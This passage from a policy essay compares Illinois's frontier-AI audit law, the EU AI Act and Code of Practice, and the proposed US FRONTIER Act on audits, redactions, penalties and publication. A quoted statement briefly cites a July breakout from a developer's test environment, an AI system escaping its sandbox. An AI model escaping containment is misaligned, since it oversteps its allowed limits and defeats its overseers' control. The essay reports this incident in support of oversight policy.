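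The grounds for redaction are the same as in California, and the developer must describe and justify each cut. This is close to a rule that companies may cut only for listed reasons and must mark the cuts, but here the developer alone judges whether a reason applies. Even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted report. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. In Europe, by contrast, platforms must send the Commission their full Digital Services Act audits.

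A developer that doesn't commission the audit, doesn't publish it or makes a banned false statement can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. If a court counted each year's missing report as one violation, a developer that published nothing for five years would owe at most $13 million. If it expected publishing to bring $20 million in legal costs, it would save money by breaking the law, but everyone would know it had done so. That may deter developers more than the fine, since $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million.

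Outsiders may not learn of a theft from the incident reports either. Under the Act, unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copied the weights but hadn't yet used them would not trigger a report.

### What Europe sends to the regulator

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that violate them.

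The Act doesn't require a developer to hire an outside auditor. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and developers that don't sign must satisfy the Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

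Under that chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A signatory can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early and openly for evaluators and couldn't find any. Each signatory also sets a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it means to stop, including insiders. The recommended security measures include outside reviews where systemic risk makes them necessary, but a signatory may use alternatives that achieve the same aim.

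A signatory describes all this in a "Model Report" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It attaches the outside evaluators' reports if confidentiality agreements permit, and if it used no outside evaluators, it explains why. The evaluators keep control over whether their own findings become public. This helps an evaluator that has negotiated the right to publish, but the Code doesn't give that right to one whose contract forbids publication.

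The public receives much less information than regulators do. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. These summaries include a high-level account of the results and protective measures, but may omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the signatories' safeguards. The Code does not require developers to publish outside security reviews. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators.

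The European approach has advantages for security, because the regulator can read details that would help an intruder without making them public. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Its fines are much larger than American ones, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer this much for giving it incorrect or misleading information. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the AI Office has failed to act on a worrying report.

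### The FRONTIER Act bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. The bill went to two House committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further step as of 9 September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

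The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large frontier developers to commission a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's. A developer counts as large if, in the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents.

A very large developer is one with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. Besides the yearly audit, it would need a licensed verification organisation to assess at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate. In the example of the two frameworks, this assessor could criticise the rival for promising too little. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about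 whether a model meets that standard, particularly if one expected the model to cure diseases.

The assessor would send its report to the developer and to an Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it before the government saw it. Suppose both receive the report on 1 March:

1. By 15 March, the developer tells the assessor what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
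2. Within seven days of that, and so by 22 March at the latest, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. By 31 March, the developer sends the government a follow-up report that includes this opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.

Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have joined the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they think goes too far. The Under Secretary could read the full report in private and would have 30 days to decide. The bill would provide the neutral decision-maker that OpenAI's agreements with its assessors lack, though neither the assessor nor the public could ask for a review.

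The public could miss important updates to an assessment. If an assessor learned that its favourable conclusion was no longer valid, it would have to tell the government within seven days, but the developer wouldn't have to publish this supplementary report. The favourable assessment could therefore stay on the developer's website for months after the assessor had reported that it was no longer valid. The developer also wouldn't have to publish the follow-up report, so readers would see the recommended repairs but not whether the assessor considered the response adequate.

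The bill's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that would pay $20 million to avoid publication could benefit from ignoring the Illinois law, but under the bill its potential fine would exceed $20 million after 20 days. The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than the bans in the state laws because it covers only those a developer knowingly makes in its transparency reports.

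The most contentious question has been whether Congress should override state laws. The sponsors' earlier proposal, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

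The FRONTIER Act's sections on audits and verification don't cancel state audit and disclosure requirements, so a general override would have to come from another part of the bill or an amendment. These sections would override state law on one point, by making licensed assessors immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A victim or a victim's representative could sue only in federal court, for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct.

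Illinois lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could therefore replace most of the state's requirements without overriding them.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who is covered | Is an outside audit required? | Criteria | What must be published | Permitted redactions | Maximum penalty |
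|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No | The developer's own framework | Framework; report on each new model, including outsiders' involvement | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws; described and justified | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
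| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Auditors that want state designation | No | Criteria set by a state agency | The agency's criteria | Auditors' reports to the state: as in SB 53 | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Auditors of controls needed to comply with state law | No | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Register of auditors and their procedures | Trade secrets in the procedures | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
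| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Similar to SB 53 | Yes, yearly | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted audit report | As in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Developers of models with systemic risk | Not by the Act; the Code expects outside model evaluations, with exceptions | The Act's general duties and the Code's measures | Summaries, where needed to assess or mitigate risk | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
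| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | Yes, yearly; also six-monthly assessments of the largest | The developer's own framework; for the largest, adequacy too | Summary and redacted reports | Similar to SB 53, plus risk-prevention mechanisms; officials can challenge cuts in the six-monthly assessments | $1 million per violation per day |

Only Illinois's law makes the text of a required audit public, though the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. The European Code provides for a summary written by the developer, which may describe an outside evaluator's findings only in general terms. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the public learns little more than whether outsiders helped assess a model. AB 1405 will make the auditors' identities public, but not which developers they have audited.

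The laws also rarely give officials or the public the full results of a demanding audit. European officials can see sensitive details but may have no outside security review to read. Illinois will require annual audits, but its officials are entitled only to the redacted text. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since officials could read the full assessments of the largest developers and the public would get a redacted copy.

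### Should publication be compulsory?

Some opponents think these laws have come too early. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and ways of judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The final law refers auditors to industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that some do not yet exist.

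The same objection applies more strongly to compulsory publication. If Illinois's first auditors have no agreed way to test how securely model weights are stored, they may report only what they can defend, such as whether a policy exists and who signed it. Readers would learn little from these reports, and might be worse off if they took a clean statutory audit as proof of good security.

Another fear is industry capture, in which auditors and officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, auditors would still depend on the companies that pay them. AI companies may have supported the Illinois bill because they want honest scrutiny, or because they expect to pass the audits easily.

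The FRONTIER Act contains some protection against capture. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives assessors a strong reason to record problems, though they might list every conceivable weakness and make the serious ones harder to find. The immunity from lawsuits reduces the pressure to be thorough, since victims couldn't sue a careless assessor.

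Supporters of mandatory rules reply that voluntary disclosure has been tried and has fallen short. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, includes a statement calling the July breakout from a developer's test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". At the AB 1405 hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argued that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. The comparison is helpful but makes AI auditing seem more mature than it is, because AI auditors don't yet have detailed standards like those in financial accounting.

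The better argument for requiring audits and their publication is that once every large developer must publish an audit report each year, a missing report shows that the company broke the law by either skipping the audit or hiding it. Thresholds based on revenue and computing power also leave a company much less room to decide that the rules don't apply to it than New York City's hiring law does, although outsiders may have to rely on the developer's own figure for computing power.

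A developer that must publish its audit can still choose its auditor, write an undemanding framework and redact heavily. Box-ticking is therefore a strong objection to audits that measure a company only against its own promises, as Illinois requires. It is a weaker objection to publication itself, because a private audit against the same promises would be just as superficial and fewer people could notice.
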